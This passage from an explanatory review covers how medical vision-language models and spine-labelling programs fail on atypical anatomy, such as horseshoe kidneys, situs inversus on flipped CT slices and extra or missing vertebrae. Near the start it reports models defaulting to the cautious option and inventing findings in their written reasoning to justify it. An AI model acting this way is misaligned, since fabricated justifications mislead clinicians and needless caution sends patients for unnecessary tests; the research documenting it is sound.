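| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 20.0% | 48.6% |
| Always the cautious option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The simple rule does better than GPT-5 on the atypical images without using any image, even though GPT-5's results on those images alone make it look like a safe assistant for patients with rare anatomy. Over all 70 images, GPT-5 answered 39 correctly and the rule 35. Gemini answered 43 correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence, but not much, that Gemini used the images.

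The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. In several cases, a model invented findings to justify the cautious choice, or treated the presence of a cautious option in the question as evidence for choosing it.

This bias would affect different patients from the counting errors. A model that defaults to "two kidneys" miscounts when a patient has a horseshoe kidney, while one that defaults to caution would send many patients with typical anatomy for unnecessary tests. A hospital that tested the model only on patients with variants would miss the second problem.

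Mayer and colleagues call this test exploratory, and the results could change with the wording of the questions. They also had little clinical information about the patients, so some typical images may have contained another reason for caution. Asking the same questions without the images would have shown more directly how much the wording affected the answers.

### When the text and the image disagree

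Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of control on chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open systems, including five vision-language models and two language models that received no image. MedGemma-27B-text, one of the language models, answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the five vision-language models achieved. On a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

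Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question but swapped the X-ray. For example, if a model correctly said that an X-ray showed fluid around the lung, its answer should change to "no" when the new X-ray came from a patient without fluid. The three vision-language models that made meaningful use of the image changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers in such swaps. They also changed 22% to 26% of their correct answers when the new X-ray came from another patient with the same finding, even though the answer should have stayed the same. Of the other two models, one answered "yes" whatever the image, and the other changed its answers about equally often in both kinds of swap.

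Some of the labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect reader might not change every answer. On a balanced set of 200 cases, one radiologist agreed with 82% of the labels and another with 86%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73% on the same set.

The models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had used the relevant part of the image. Some correct answers changed when the researchers blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, which means those answers had depended on that area. The models had been slightly less confident in these answers than in the correct answers that stayed the same.

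These tests used common findings and open models, so they do not measure how GPT-5 would read a horseshoe kidney. A hospital could still use the method by asking a model the same question about a scan with a horseshoe kidney and one without.

The prompt in these tests contained only a question. In a hospital, it may also include the reason for the scan and earlier reports, which can help when they are correct. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper by Buckley and colleagues, which found that models do better on clinical image challenges when the case contains more informative text.

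In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text accompanying an image is wrong. They had models classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using the image and text from the patient's records. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but was still 82% when they kept the original text and swapped the X-ray instead.

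These numbers need some care because GPT-5 also scored 83% with the text alone and only 67% with the image alone. The text evidently gave away much of the answer, so relying on it worked well until the researchers changed it. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* warns of a similar problem with its own near-perfect text-only score. Restrepo and colleagues' result shows that models usually follow the text when it directly contradicts the image, but not how often a short referral note would mislead them. Irrelevant text reduced the strongest models' accuracy much less. Adding five reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, but lowered that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, from 79% to 66%.

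*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, under conditions closer to an ordinary referral. For 240 chest X-rays, a radiologist rewrote the stated reason for the examination, the previous report or a preliminary note so that it pointed to a plausible but wrong finding. When the reason for the examination was misleading, an average of 45.6% of the answers that the models had got right from the image alone became wrong. For the most disruptive kind of text, the figure was 78.1%.

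Part of this was general instability, because misleading images, such as an X-ray from another patient, also led the models to change many correct answers to wrong ones. But after misleading text, 74.6% of the new errors named the finding that the text suggested, compared with 17.6% after misleading images. The task was also very hard for the models, which had to choose one of 12 labels. Without any text, GPT-5.5 was right on only about 73 of the 240 X-rays, so its own rates are based on few cases.

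None of these chest X-ray studies tested anatomical variants. Together with the suggested-answer experiment, they make it likely that a referral or an old report could steer a model's reading of unusual anatomy, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. For example, a radiologist might sign a draft report that describes two normal kidneys in a patient with a horseshoe kidney. A model given that report with next year's scan may repeat the mistake even if the bridge between the kidneys is clearly visible. If a model instead reports a horseshoe kidney because the referral mentions one, a hospital could mistake this for evidence that the model can recognise the condition. A test should therefore include the same scans with and without the accompanying text.

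### Where the error might arise

The suggested-answer experiment seems to implicate the decoder, though the encoder could still be partly responsible. In the usual design, the encoder receives only the image, so changing the prompt cannot change its output, and the change in the answer must happen later. But if the encoder's output contains little information about the bridge between the kidneys, the decoder has little evidence to weigh against the prompt's suggestion.

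The comparison of image vectors by Mayer and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Besides measuring distances, they plotted the averaged vectors and found that images grouped mainly by body region, with typical and atypical images of the same region often close together. We would expect this even from a good encoder, since a scan of a horseshoe kidney looks much more like other abdominal scans than like an X-ray of a hand. The plot shows that atypical anatomy isn't a dominant feature of the averaged vectors, but they may still contain information about it.

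A better test would train a simple classifier to detect the bridge from the separate patch vectors, much as Vo and colleagues did for animals' legs. That would require far more kidney images than the few in the benchmark. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly used simple classifiers to detect common chest findings from the output of an encoder built for chest X-rays. The classifiers scored 68.5% (the average of sensitivity and specificity), slightly better than any of the vision-language models. This suggests that image features can contain information that vision-language models fail to use, although those models have different encoders from the one tested.

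### Training models on anatomy

Developers could also train models on more images of rare variants, as Mayer and colleagues suggest, but real images are scarce, which also makes it harder to generate realistic artificial ones. There appears to be no published training method with measured gains on rare anatomy. The closest work from 2026 trains models on general anatomy or on disease.

*CheXanatomy* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained to locate anatomical structures on chest X-rays. This training gave the model a clear advantage on a related task when it had at most 3% of that task's training data, but the advantage shrank as the data increased. Training the image encoder further had little effect, so the researchers suggest that anatomical reasoning mainly develops in the parts of the model after the encoder.

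Other developers have focused on the encoder. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) first trained the encoder and projection layer of a heart MRI model on 128,915 anatomy questions, leaving its language model unchanged. It then trained the model on 42,799 clinical questions, with an added component that predicts where each structure lies and guides the model's attention there. *ΔRepresentation* (2026) trains an encoder to compare a scan with an estimate of how it would look without disease. A similar comparison might help with anatomical variants, but this method learns from outlines of diseased tissue, and the bridge of a horseshoe kidney is not diseased.

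This kind of training could even make the problem worse. If nearly all the hearts in the training data are on the left, a component that predicts where the heart lies may direct the model's attention to the left in a patient with situs inversus. Developers can check for this by testing the model on typical and atypical images before and after training. If accuracy rises on typical images and falls on atypical ones, the training has probably strengthened the anatomical prior.

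## Where organs lie: questions about position on rotated CT scans

A model that relies on typical anatomy may report the liver on the right in a person with situs inversus, whose liver is on the left. Scans of such people are scarce, so researchers have flipped and rotated ordinary scans to create thousands of test images. However, a flipped scan differs from a scan of a patient with reversed organs in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

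### The patient's right is on the image's left

Radiologists view a CT slice as if looking from the feet toward the head of a patient lying face up. The patient's right side therefore appears on the left of the image, and so does a normally placed liver. In a report, "right" always means the patient's right, so a mass in the right kidney appears on the left of the image.

Mirroring a slice from a typical patient moves the liver to the right of the image and the stomach to the left, while the spine stays at the bottom. An unaltered slice from a patient with complete situs inversus looks much the same, so it is impossible to tell from the organs alone whether the image or the patient is reversed.

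A side marker can show whether an image has been mirrored or the patient's organs are reversed. On an X-ray, the marker is a letter "R" or "L" that the radiographer places beside the patient, and it appears backwards if someone mirrors the image afterwards. A CT file records the patient's orientation as data, which viewing software uses to display letters at the edges of the image. Exporting a slice as an ordinary picture can remove both the data and the letters. Without them, a model that receives only the picture can't distinguish a mirrored scan from a scan of a patient with reversed organs.

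Rotating a slice causes less confusion than mirroring it. Turning a slice by 180 degrees also moves the liver to the right of the image, but it moves the spine to the top, so a reader can see that the slice was rotated and turn it back. No rotation makes a typical body look like a mirrored one.

### The MIRP test

*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning). The researchers took 4,878 abdominal slices from two public CT collections and flipped and rotated them at random. Each slice came with a yes-or-no question about two structures, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The researchers worked out the correct answers from the centres of outlines drawn by a segmentation program. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%.

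The four models were GPT-4o, Pixtral 12B, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus Pro 7B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The prompt described the image as an abdominal CT slice and told the model to base its answer on the image rather than on anatomy. All four scored about 50%.

A score of 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that it is giving the answer for typical anatomy regardless of the image. The question "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" shows how to tell these apart. In a typical patient the liver is to the right of the stomach, but its place in the image depends on the view:

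| View of the slice | Liver's place in the image | Correct answer for the image | Answer from typical anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Left of the stomach | No | Yes |
| Mirrored | Right of the stomach | Yes | Yes |
| Turned by 180° | Right of the stomach | Yes | Yes |
| Mirrored and turned by 180° | Left of the stomach | No | Yes |

A model that relies on typical anatomy answers "yes" every time. Its answers match the image in two of the four views and typical anatomy in all four. If a model guesses, its answers match each about half the time. If it reads the image correctly, its answers match the image in all four views and typical anatomy in two.

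Wolf and colleagues therefore scored the answers to the left/right questions against both:

| Model | Answers that match the image | Answers that match typical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect is. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions from typical anatomy. Its other answers, whether it guesses or reads the image, will match typical anatomy about half the time, because the flips and rotations are random. Then

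share matching typical anatomy = a + (1 − a)/2

For GPT-4o, 75.7% gives *a* = 51%. It behaved as if it answered about half of the left/right questions from typical anatomy and guessed the rest. For Pixtral, *a* is 15%.

The results for the separate views mostly fit this. GPT-4o and Pixtral did better than chance on slices that were either mirrored or rotated by 180 degrees, where the image and typical anatomy agree. Wolf and colleagues describe performance in every other view as chance level. That can't be quite right for GPT-4o's left/right answers, because they averaged 50.6% and some views were above 50%, so others were below it. In the usual view, an answer based on typical anatomy is always wrong about the image.

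### Replacing organ names with letters

The models might also have failed because they could not find the organs on a grey CT slice. To make the organs easier to find, Wolf and colleagues placed markers on the two structures and named them in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" The models then only had to compare the positions of two markers, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose only to about 60%, and Pixtral's to 55% with coloured dots.

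The researchers then removed the organ names and asked, "Is the letter A below the letter B?" GPT-4o scored over 85%, and Pixtral reached 76% with dots as markers. The markers were in the same places as before, so the difference can't be explained by the models failing to find the organs, and naming the organs made them worse at a comparison they could otherwise do.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o's knowledge of anatomy influenced its answers, but some of that influence may have come from misunderstanding the questions. In medicine, "right" means the patient's right, and "below" can mean nearer the feet. GPT-4o may have taken the questions to be about the patient's body, despite the prompt. If so, "yes" is a sensible answer to the liver question in every view, since a typical patient's liver is on the patient's right however the image is rotated. With no side marker, typical anatomy is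 also the best available guide to which side is which. The experiment doesn't distinguish this misunderstanding from a failure to use the image.

For Janus Pro and Llama 3.2, the evidence for an anatomical prior is weak or absent. Janus Pro's answers matched typical anatomy no more often than guesses would. Llama's 54.7% is slightly above chance, and the difference may not be luck given a few thousand questions, but it is small. Both models also did poorly when the researchers showed them two markers on a plain white background and asked which was higher or further left. Janus Pro was right about 68% of the time, compared with 87% for Pixtral. A model that struggles with this task will fail on CT scans with or without an anatomical prior.

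The conference published its peer reviews of the paper, and one reviewer recommended rejection. The reviewer objected that the study had not tested whether the models could recognise organs at all, for example by asking whether a liver was visible, and had not linked position errors to clinical decisions. Wolf and colleagues replied that they had run such a recognition test early on but left it out of the paper, and that its results were consistent with their main findings. They agreed that tests on clinical tasks should come next.

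### Newer models on medical scans

Newer models have superseded all four, and there appear to be no published MIRP scores for the leading models of 2026. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) reports MIRP scores for two small, older open models. On 938 questions, MedGemma 4B, which Google trained for medicine, scored 51.8%, and Qwen2-VL 7B scored 51.6%. If half of the correct answers were "yes", MedGemma's other published scores imply that it answered "yes" to about 97% of the questions.

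Abel and colleagues then gave the comparison to separate software. Their system turns each question into three parts, such as "liver, left of, spleen". A purpose-built detector draws a box around each organ, and a fixed rule compares the centres of the boxes. Accuracy rose to 91.6% with MedGemma and 94.1% with Qwen2-VL. The design also makes mistakes easier to trace. Of the 55 errors with Qwen2-VL, 28 came from imprecise boxes, 12 from organs that the detector missed and 15 from misread questions.

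This approach is promising for displaced organs because the fixed rule doesn't depend on where the liver normally sits. The detector might, though. Abel and colleagues trained it partly on MIRP slices, so its training data presumably included livers on both sides of the image, which ordinary upright scans alone would not have provided. The detector also keeps only the highest-confidence box for each organ, so it would discard the second copy of a duplicated structure.

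In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with multiple-choice questions about direction, size and volume on CT and other scans. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 43.1%. LLaVA-Med, a medical model from 2024, had the best score on direction, 73.8%, so a hospital can't assume that a newer or larger model will judge direction better.

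To remove questions that models could answer without the scan, Trinh and colleagues gave three language models only the text of each question and dropped any that at least two answered correctly. Scores on the remaining questions still reflect more than image reading. One model scored 1.7%, far below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

*SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about scans of healthy people, some of them about left and right, and reports no model scores. Healthy scans are suitable for checking basic skills, but if every liver in a test is on the patient's right, a model can answer correctly without finding the liver. *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?* (2026) likewise acknowledges that questions about relative position protect less well than some other tasks against answers based on typical anatomy.

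### How models tell left from right

The MIRP results raise the question of whether models can tell left from right at all. Some small models do this well on ordinary photographs. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B answered 90% and 93% of left/right questions correctly.

They also investigated where this information comes from. An image encoder attaches a position code to each patch of the picture, which identifies the patch's row and column. For a picture with *W* columns of patches, numbered from 0, Cui and colleagues replaced each column number *w* with

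w′ = W − 1 − w

and left the pixels alone. In a picture with 32 columns, a patch at the far left then has the code for the far right. With this change, three models gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored photograph on 84% to 93% of the questions. Without it, they did so on only 6% to 20%. Mirroring the position numbers in the language decoder instead changed hardly any answers.

Some of the effect comes from disrupting the codes. Each question had two options, so any answer that changed became the opposite one. Sliding the codes sideways by half the picture's width, without mirroring them, also reversed most of the answers. But random rearrangements reversed more answers when they swapped the order of the two objects than when they kept it, which suggests that the models use the order in the codes.

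Nobody has shown that this holds for CT scans, and the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. If it does hold for CT scans, the code indicates the picture's left and right, not the patient's. Cui and colleagues point out that the correct answer in the viewer's terms changes when someone displays a radiograph in a different convention, so software that acts on such answers must take into account whether the image is mirrored.

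Their analysis of errors suggests an easy check. If a cup is to the left of a plate, the plate is to the right of the cup, so a correct answer should reverse when the question swaps the two objects. In 64% to 93% of the models' errors, the answer stayed the same. A hospital could ask a model where the liver is relative to the stomach, then where the stomach is relative to the liver. Contradictory answers would reveal an error without anyone looking at the scan. Consistent answers would prove less, because a model that always answers from typical anatomy would also be consistent.

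### Checking that an image is the right way round

Software could check an image's orientation before interpreting it. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *MedObvious*, tested 17 models on 1,880 tasks involving similar checks. In most tasks, the model had to identify which image in a grid of four or nine medical images did not belong, if any. The odd one out might be flipped, show a different part of the body or come from a different type of scanner. The best model averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert.

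Many of the errors were false alarms. GPT-5 nano was right on 73.1% of the tasks that contained a fault but only 14.8% of those that didn't. Most of the models MedObvious tested are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and its overall scores combine flipped images with other faults, so the results don't show how well a current model would spot a mirrored scan.

An accurate check could also be dangerous for a patient with situs inversus. If the software classifies an image as mirrored because the liver is on the left, it will reject a correct scan. If it then flips the image, the radiologist will also see organs in their typical positions. A safer check would use the side marker or the orientation data in the file.

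### A mirrored scan and a patient with reversed organs

A picture with the liver to the right of the stomach and the spine at the bottom could be a mirrored scan of a typical patient or an unaltered scan of a patient with situs inversus. For the mirrored scan, MIRP's correct answer to "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" is "yes", because the question is about the image. A surgeon who asks the same question about the unaltered scan means the patient's right, so the correct answer is "no". A model that answers from typical anatomy would say "yes" both times, which would earn a point in MIRP but mislead the surgeon.

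MIRP therefore does not provide an error rate for patients with situs inversus. It does show that GPT-4o's left/right answers depended very little on the image, so a similar model would probably report typical positions even for a patient with reversed organs.

Hospitals also rarely show an abdomen with the spine at the top or side, so a model may do badly on rotated slices because of the odd view rather than the position of the organs. A peer reviewer asked how the models would do on upright images in which only the organs had moved. Wolf and colleagues replied that the models also did poorly on slices they had not flipped or rotated. This suggests that odd views were not the only problem, but it does not answer the reviewer's question, because the organs in those slices were in their usual places.

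A hospital could get closer to an answer by mirroring ordinary scans and then adding an "R" at the left of the picture, its usual place. The mirrored scan would then look like one from a patient with reversed organs. The liver would be on the right of the picture, and the model should report that it is on the patient's left. For the original scan with the same marker, the model should report the patient's right. The two pictures would differ only in the mirroring, so a wrong answer on the mirrored one alone would point to the reversed anatomy as the cause.

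Mirrored scans would test only complete reversal, in which every organ moves together. Surgery or a tumour can displace a single organ, and some people are born with only some of their organs reversed, so real cases are still necessary. They are hard to collect. AdversarialAnatomyBench has only four cases for the tip of the heart, and a hospital that sees two patients with situs inversus a year would have only about 20 in a ten-year archive.

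## Counting vertebrae in spines with one too many or too few

Surgeons and radiologists name a vertebra by its place in the spine. Most people have seven cervical vertebrae in the neck (C1 to C7), twelve thoracic vertebrae that carry the ribs (T1 to T12) and five lumbar vertebrae in the lower back (L1 to L5). Below L5 is the sacrum, a block of fused vertebrae that starts with S1. A person with an enumeration anomaly may have eleven or thirteen thoracic vertebrae, or four or six lumbar ones. Software that assumes the usual numbers will misname some of these vertebrae, and a surgeon who relies on the names may operate in the wrong place.

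### Why a lumbar scan is not enough

Neighbouring vertebrae look much alike. Only C1 and C2 have shapes distinctive enough to identify with certainty, according to *Imaging persistent spinal pain syndrome and spine surgery complications*, a 2026 guide for radiologists. The most reliable method is therefore to find C2 on an image of the whole spine and count down. But surgeons usually plan lumbar operations on scans that run only from about T12 to S1, which do not show C2 (Schwing, Schehr and colleagues, *CTSpinoPelvic1K*, 2026).

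If the image doesn't include C2, the usual approach is to call the vertebra just above the sacrum L5 and count up. This gives the right names only if the patient has five lumbar vertebrae. Ribs can help, but the lowest ribs may be very short or absent, and some people have a small rib on L1 (an estimated 2.1%, according to the 2024 meta-analysis *Prevalence and characteristics of lumbar ribs*). Other landmarks include an artery to the right kidney, which usually lies near the disc between L1 and L2, and a ligament that usually attaches to L5. Tins and Balain (2016), in *Incidence of numerical variants and transitional lumbosacral vertebrae on whole-spine MRI*, conclude that all the proposed landmarks are unreliable.

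A transitional vertebra at the top of the sacrum makes counting harder because the person counting may not know where to start. L5 may be partly fused to the sacrum, or S1 partly separate from it, but the odd shape is at least a warning. Tins and Balain counted down from C2 in 418 patients and found that 32 (7.7%) had one free vertebra more or fewer than usual but a normal-looking border with the sacrum, so their spines would have looked ordinary on a lumbar scan. Only 14 patients (3.3%) had a transitional vertebra at the sacrum. Their hospital has since added an overview of the whole spine to every lumbar MRI, which takes about 30 seconds.

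Other studies report much higher rates of transitional vertebrae. Schwing and colleagues cite a range of 10% to 29% for the general population, and *The prevalence of transitional vertebrae in the lumbar spine* found them on abdominal X-rays in 35.6% of 211 people. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define a transitional vertebra. The most common type in the X-ray study, at 14.7%, was only an enlarged bony projection on one side of the vertebra, which some researchers don't count because it has little clinical importance.

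Estimates of enumeration anomalies vary too. Tins and Balain cite a study of 750 outpatients in which 14.5% had six lumbar vertebrae and 5.3% had four. The study assumed everyone had 12 thoracic vertebrae, so it would have recorded a person with 13 thoracic and five lumbar vertebrae as having six lumbar.

### From a wrong name to the wrong operation

Suppose a patient has six lumbar vertebrae, and the disc between the fourth and fifth presses on a nerve. A radiologist counts down from C2 and reports a herniated disc at L4–L5. In the operating room, the surgeon takes a side-view X-ray, calls the lowest free vertebra L5 and counts up. That vertebra is really L6, so the surgeon mistakes the L5–L6 disc for L4–L5 and operates one level too low.

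If the radiologist had also counted up from the sacrum, the report would have called the damaged disc L3–L4. That name would have been wrong, but the surgeon would have used it too and found the right disc. The greatest danger is that two people count differently. The 2026 guide for radiologists reports from experience that level errors often happen this way.

The same mismatch could arise between a surgeon and an AI-drafted report. *Wrong-Site Spine Surgery*, an advice article for radiologists, recommends counting from the top and describing any transitional vertebra in words, so that the surgeon can recognise it on an X-ray. If the draft gives only "L4–L5", the surgeon cannot tell how the software counted. A wrong name can also mislead a doctor before any operation, because doctors work out which spinal nerve is affected from where the patient has pain or numbness.

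Wrong-level surgery is rare for any one patient. *Anatomical Variations That Can Lead to Spine Surgery at the Wrong Level* (Shah, Halalmeh and colleagues, 2020) reports published rates from 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 operations. Schwing and colleagues give a rate of about 1 in 3,110, or 3.2 per 10,000. Doctors quoted in Mayo Clinic's *'Ironclad' processes to avoid wrong-site spinal surgery* think the literature understates the problem.

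Surveys of surgeons support that suspicion. *A Survey-Based Study of Wrong-Level Lumbar Spine Surgery* (Groff, Heller and colleagues, 2013) found that 47% of the 569 US surgeons who responded had operated at a wrong lumbar level at least once. At a rate of 1 in 3,110, about 28% of surgeons who performed 50 lumbar operations a year for 20 years would have made the error at least once. The survey therefore suggests a somewhat higher rate, although only 54% of the surgeons invited took part, and they may not be typical.

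Of the surveyed surgeons who had operated at the wrong level or on the wrong side, 68% said they discovered the error during surgery and then operated in the correct place, but 27% learned of it more than a day later. Only 18% of all surveyed surgeons routinely had a radiologist interpret the X-ray taken during the operation, so the surgeon's own count often goes unchecked.

There appears to be no reliable figure for the share of wrong-level operations that involve transitional vertebrae. Shah and colleagues cite an early series of 42 patients with transitional vertebrae, five of whom had surgery at the wrong level because of a naming error. That rate, 12% of patients with the variant, is probably far from typical. Mayo Clinic estimates that about 10% of people have anatomy that changes the numbering of the spine. Even if every wrong-level operation happened to someone in that group, their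 risk would be 1 in 311, given an overall rate of 1 in 3,110.

Evidence about causes is also hard to interpret because the causes can overlap. For example, a surgeon may misread an X-ray because the patient has six lumbar vertebrae. *A perspective on wrong level, wrong side, and wrong site spine surgery* (Epstein, 2021) reviews 20 studies and lists anatomical variants among the main causes, along with poor or misread X-rays and skipped checks. *Wrong site spinal surgery in the Veterans Health Administration* (Becker's Spine Review) reports 32 cases between 2000 and 2017. Problems with the X-ray or the marker placed during surgery made up 48 of the 69 causes.

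### Software with no label for a sixth lumbar vertebra

A program that labels vertebrae usually chooses from a fixed list of names, called classes. TotalSegmentator, a public program that outlines more than 100 structures on CT scans, has no class for a sixth lumbar vertebra. Schwing and colleagues explain that such a program must either shift the names of the whole spine by one level or merge two vertebrae. The table shows both errors in a patient with twelve thoracic and six lumbar vertebrae.

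| True name | Name if the labels fit at the top | Name if the labels fit at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| T12 | T12 | T11 |
| L1 | L1 | T12 |
| L2 | L2 | L1 |
| L3 | L3 | L2 |
| L4 | L4 | L3 |
| L5 | L5 | L4 |
| L6 | None left, so L6 merges with L5 or the sacrum | L5 |

An anatomical prior makes a rare label less likely, but software cannot output a label that is missing from its list of classes. Adding more training scans cannot fix this unless the list also changes. A test may not reveal the problem either, because if the people who prepared the reference labels used the same list, the software can match all their wrong labels and get a perfect score. A hospital should ask whether a product can output "L6" and "T13" before asking how accurate it is.

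A program needs the right label classes, but they are not enough. *A Computed Tomography Vertebral Segmentation Dataset with Anatomical Variations* (Liebl, Schinz and colleagues, 2021) reports that programs in a 2019 competition did well on normal spines but failed on variants that were rare in the training data. For the 2020 competition, the researchers assembled scans of 300 people and deliberately included many variants. But when a scan didn't show T1, they assumed that the patient had twelve thoracic vertebrae. This convention is reasonable, but it means that some of the reference labels rely on an assumption of typical anatomy.

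### How VERIDAH chooses a sequence

In *VERIDAH*, Möller, Schoen and colleagues (2026) describe a purpose-built system for labelling spines with enumeration anomalies. They used MRI scans of 6,291 people from the German National Cohort, a large population study, and 1,536 CT scans from their own institution. In the MRI group, 5.8% of people had a thoracic anomaly and 9.7% a lumbar one.

The MRI scans covered the whole spine. The CT scans covered different parts of it, but the researchers used only those that showed T1, because they needed it to count the thoracic vertebrae. They kept 1,000 MRI and 365 CT scans for testing and deliberately put more anomalies in the test sets. In the MRI test set, 8.2% of people had a thoracic anomaly and 14.6% had a lumbar one, compared with 5.4% and 8.8% in the training set.

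VERIDAH needs another program to locate the centre of each vertebra. It then cuts out a 3D block around each one, including parts of its neighbours, and passes the block to a neural network with four classification heads. A classification head is an output layer that answers one question:

- The label head estimates which vertebra it is, such as T5.
- The region head estimates whether it is cervical, thoracic or lumbar.
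- The transition head estimates whether it is the first or last vertebra of a region, such as the last thoracic one.
- The visibility head estimates whether the whole vertebra is in the image.

T13 and L6 are so rare that the network would have few examples to learn from. Möller and colleagues therefore labelled each T13 as a second T12 and each L6 as a second L5. They also showed the network each anomalous spine four times as often as an ordinary one. The label head has no separate class for T13 or L6, but the next step can identify either from a repeated label.

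That step compares whole sequences of labels. For each vertebra and each possible label, VERIDAH computes

label score = 0.9 × score from the label head + 1.1 × score from the region head

It adds 0.6 times the transition head's score wherever the sequence agrees with that head. For example, a sequence that makes the third vertebra the last thoracic one gains from any evidence that the third vertebra is the last thoracic one. The cost of a sequence is then

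cost = − Σ visibility × (label score + transition score)

where the sum runs over all the vertebrae in the scan. Because of the minus sign, the sequence with the lowest cost is the one that agrees best with the four heads.

VERIDAH allows only label sequences that are in order and without gaps, with at most seven cervical, 11 to 13 thoracic and four to six lumbar vertebrae. L1 may directly follow T11, for spines with 11 thoracic vertebrae. T12 and L5 may each occur twice in a row, and at the end VERIDAH renames the second T12 as T13 and the second L5 as L6.

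Möller and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scan of four vertebrae. They compare the usual sequence (T11, T12, L1, L2) with one that has an extra thoracic vertebra (T11, T12, T13, L1). The table gives the totals without the minus sign, so the sequence with the higher total is chosen.

| Evidence used | T11, T12, L1, L2 | T11, T12, T13, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label scores only | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 = **2.8** | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
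| Label and transition scores | 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3 | 2.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 = **4.1** |
| The same scores, weighted by visibility | **2.87** | 2.58 |

The usual sequence scores higher on the labels alone. The transition head then gives 1.0 to the fourth vertebra being the first lumbar one, which is true only of the sequence with T13. It also gives 0.5 each to the second and the third vertebra being the last thoracic one, which adds 0.5 to both sequences. With these scores added, the sequence with T13 scores higher.

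But the fourth vertebra is barely in the image and has a visibility of 0.1, while the third has 0.9. The totals become

usual sequence: 0.9 + (0.8 + 0.5) + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.87

anomalous sequence: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.6 + 1.0) = 2.58

and the usual sequence wins again. Discounting a vertebra at the edge of the scan is sensible, because the network sees little of it. If the patient really had a thirteenth thoracic vertebra, though, VERIDAH would have discounted the evidence that showed it.

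### Results on ordinary and anomalous spines

The researchers compared VERIDAH with a method by Meng and colleagues on CT, and with the programs SpineNetV2 and TotalSpineSeg on MRI. Meng and colleagues' method penalizes anomalous sequences, so the researchers also tested it without the penalty.

| Scans and method | Spines with every vertebra correct | Thoracic anomalies correctly labelled | Lumbar anomalies correctly labelled |
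|---|---|---|---|
| CT: VERIDAH | 99.18% | 96.30% | 97.22% |
| CT: Meng and colleagues | 77.81% | 11.11% | 61.11% |
| CT: Meng and colleagues, no penalty | 77.26% | 14.81% | 61.11% |
| MRI: VERIDAH | 98.30% | 87.80% | 94.48% |
| MRI: TotalSpineSeg | 94.24% | 27.63% | 83.04% |
| MRI: SpineNetV2 | 91.49% | 0% | 83.72% |

In their summary, Möller and colleagues compare VERIDAH's 99.18% on CT with 77.26% for the version without the penalty, although the original version did slightly better. The choice of comparison makes little difference to the result.

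Anomalies explain less than half of the gap on CT. The percentages imply that Meng and colleagues' original method missed 24 of the 27 thoracic anomalies in the test set and 14 of the 36 lumbar ones. It got 81 spines wrong in total, so at least 43 of those errors did not involve a missed anomaly. VERIDAH may also have had an advantage on ordinary spines, because it was trained on scans from the same source as the test scans. Möller and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the same performance on MRI from other scanners.

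VERIDAH still does worse on atypical anatomy. On MRI, it made at least one error in 17 of the 1,000 spines. Ten of those spines belonged to the 82 people with a thoracic anomaly, a failure rate of 12%. At most seven belonged to the other 918, a rate of less than 1%. On CT, VERIDAH missed only one of the 27 thoracic anomalies and one of the 36 lumbar ones, but these samples are too small to estimate the miss rates precisely.

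In another experiment, Möller and colleagues hid the anomalies in the training labels by relabelling the scans as if everyone had twelve thoracic vertebrae, so a T13 became an L1 and the names below it shifted. After retraining, VERIDAH correctly labelled only 25.93% of the thoracic anomalies on CT, down from 96.30%, and 63.89% of the lumbar ones, down from 97.22%. Its rules still allowed 13 thoracic vertebrae, so the drop came from the training labels. Yet it labelled every vertebra correctly in 93.70% of all the CT spines. A developer who trains on labels made by people who assume the usual count could cause the same problem without noticing.

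With only the label head and no rules about sequences, the system got 73.42% of the CT spines entirely right. Adding the rules raised this to 95.62% but lowered the share of thoracic anomalies it labelled correctly from 74.07% to 62.96%. With all four heads and the rules, both figures rose above 96%. Requiring a plausible sequence corrects many isolated mistakes, but the system also needs good evidence about where one region ends and the next begins.

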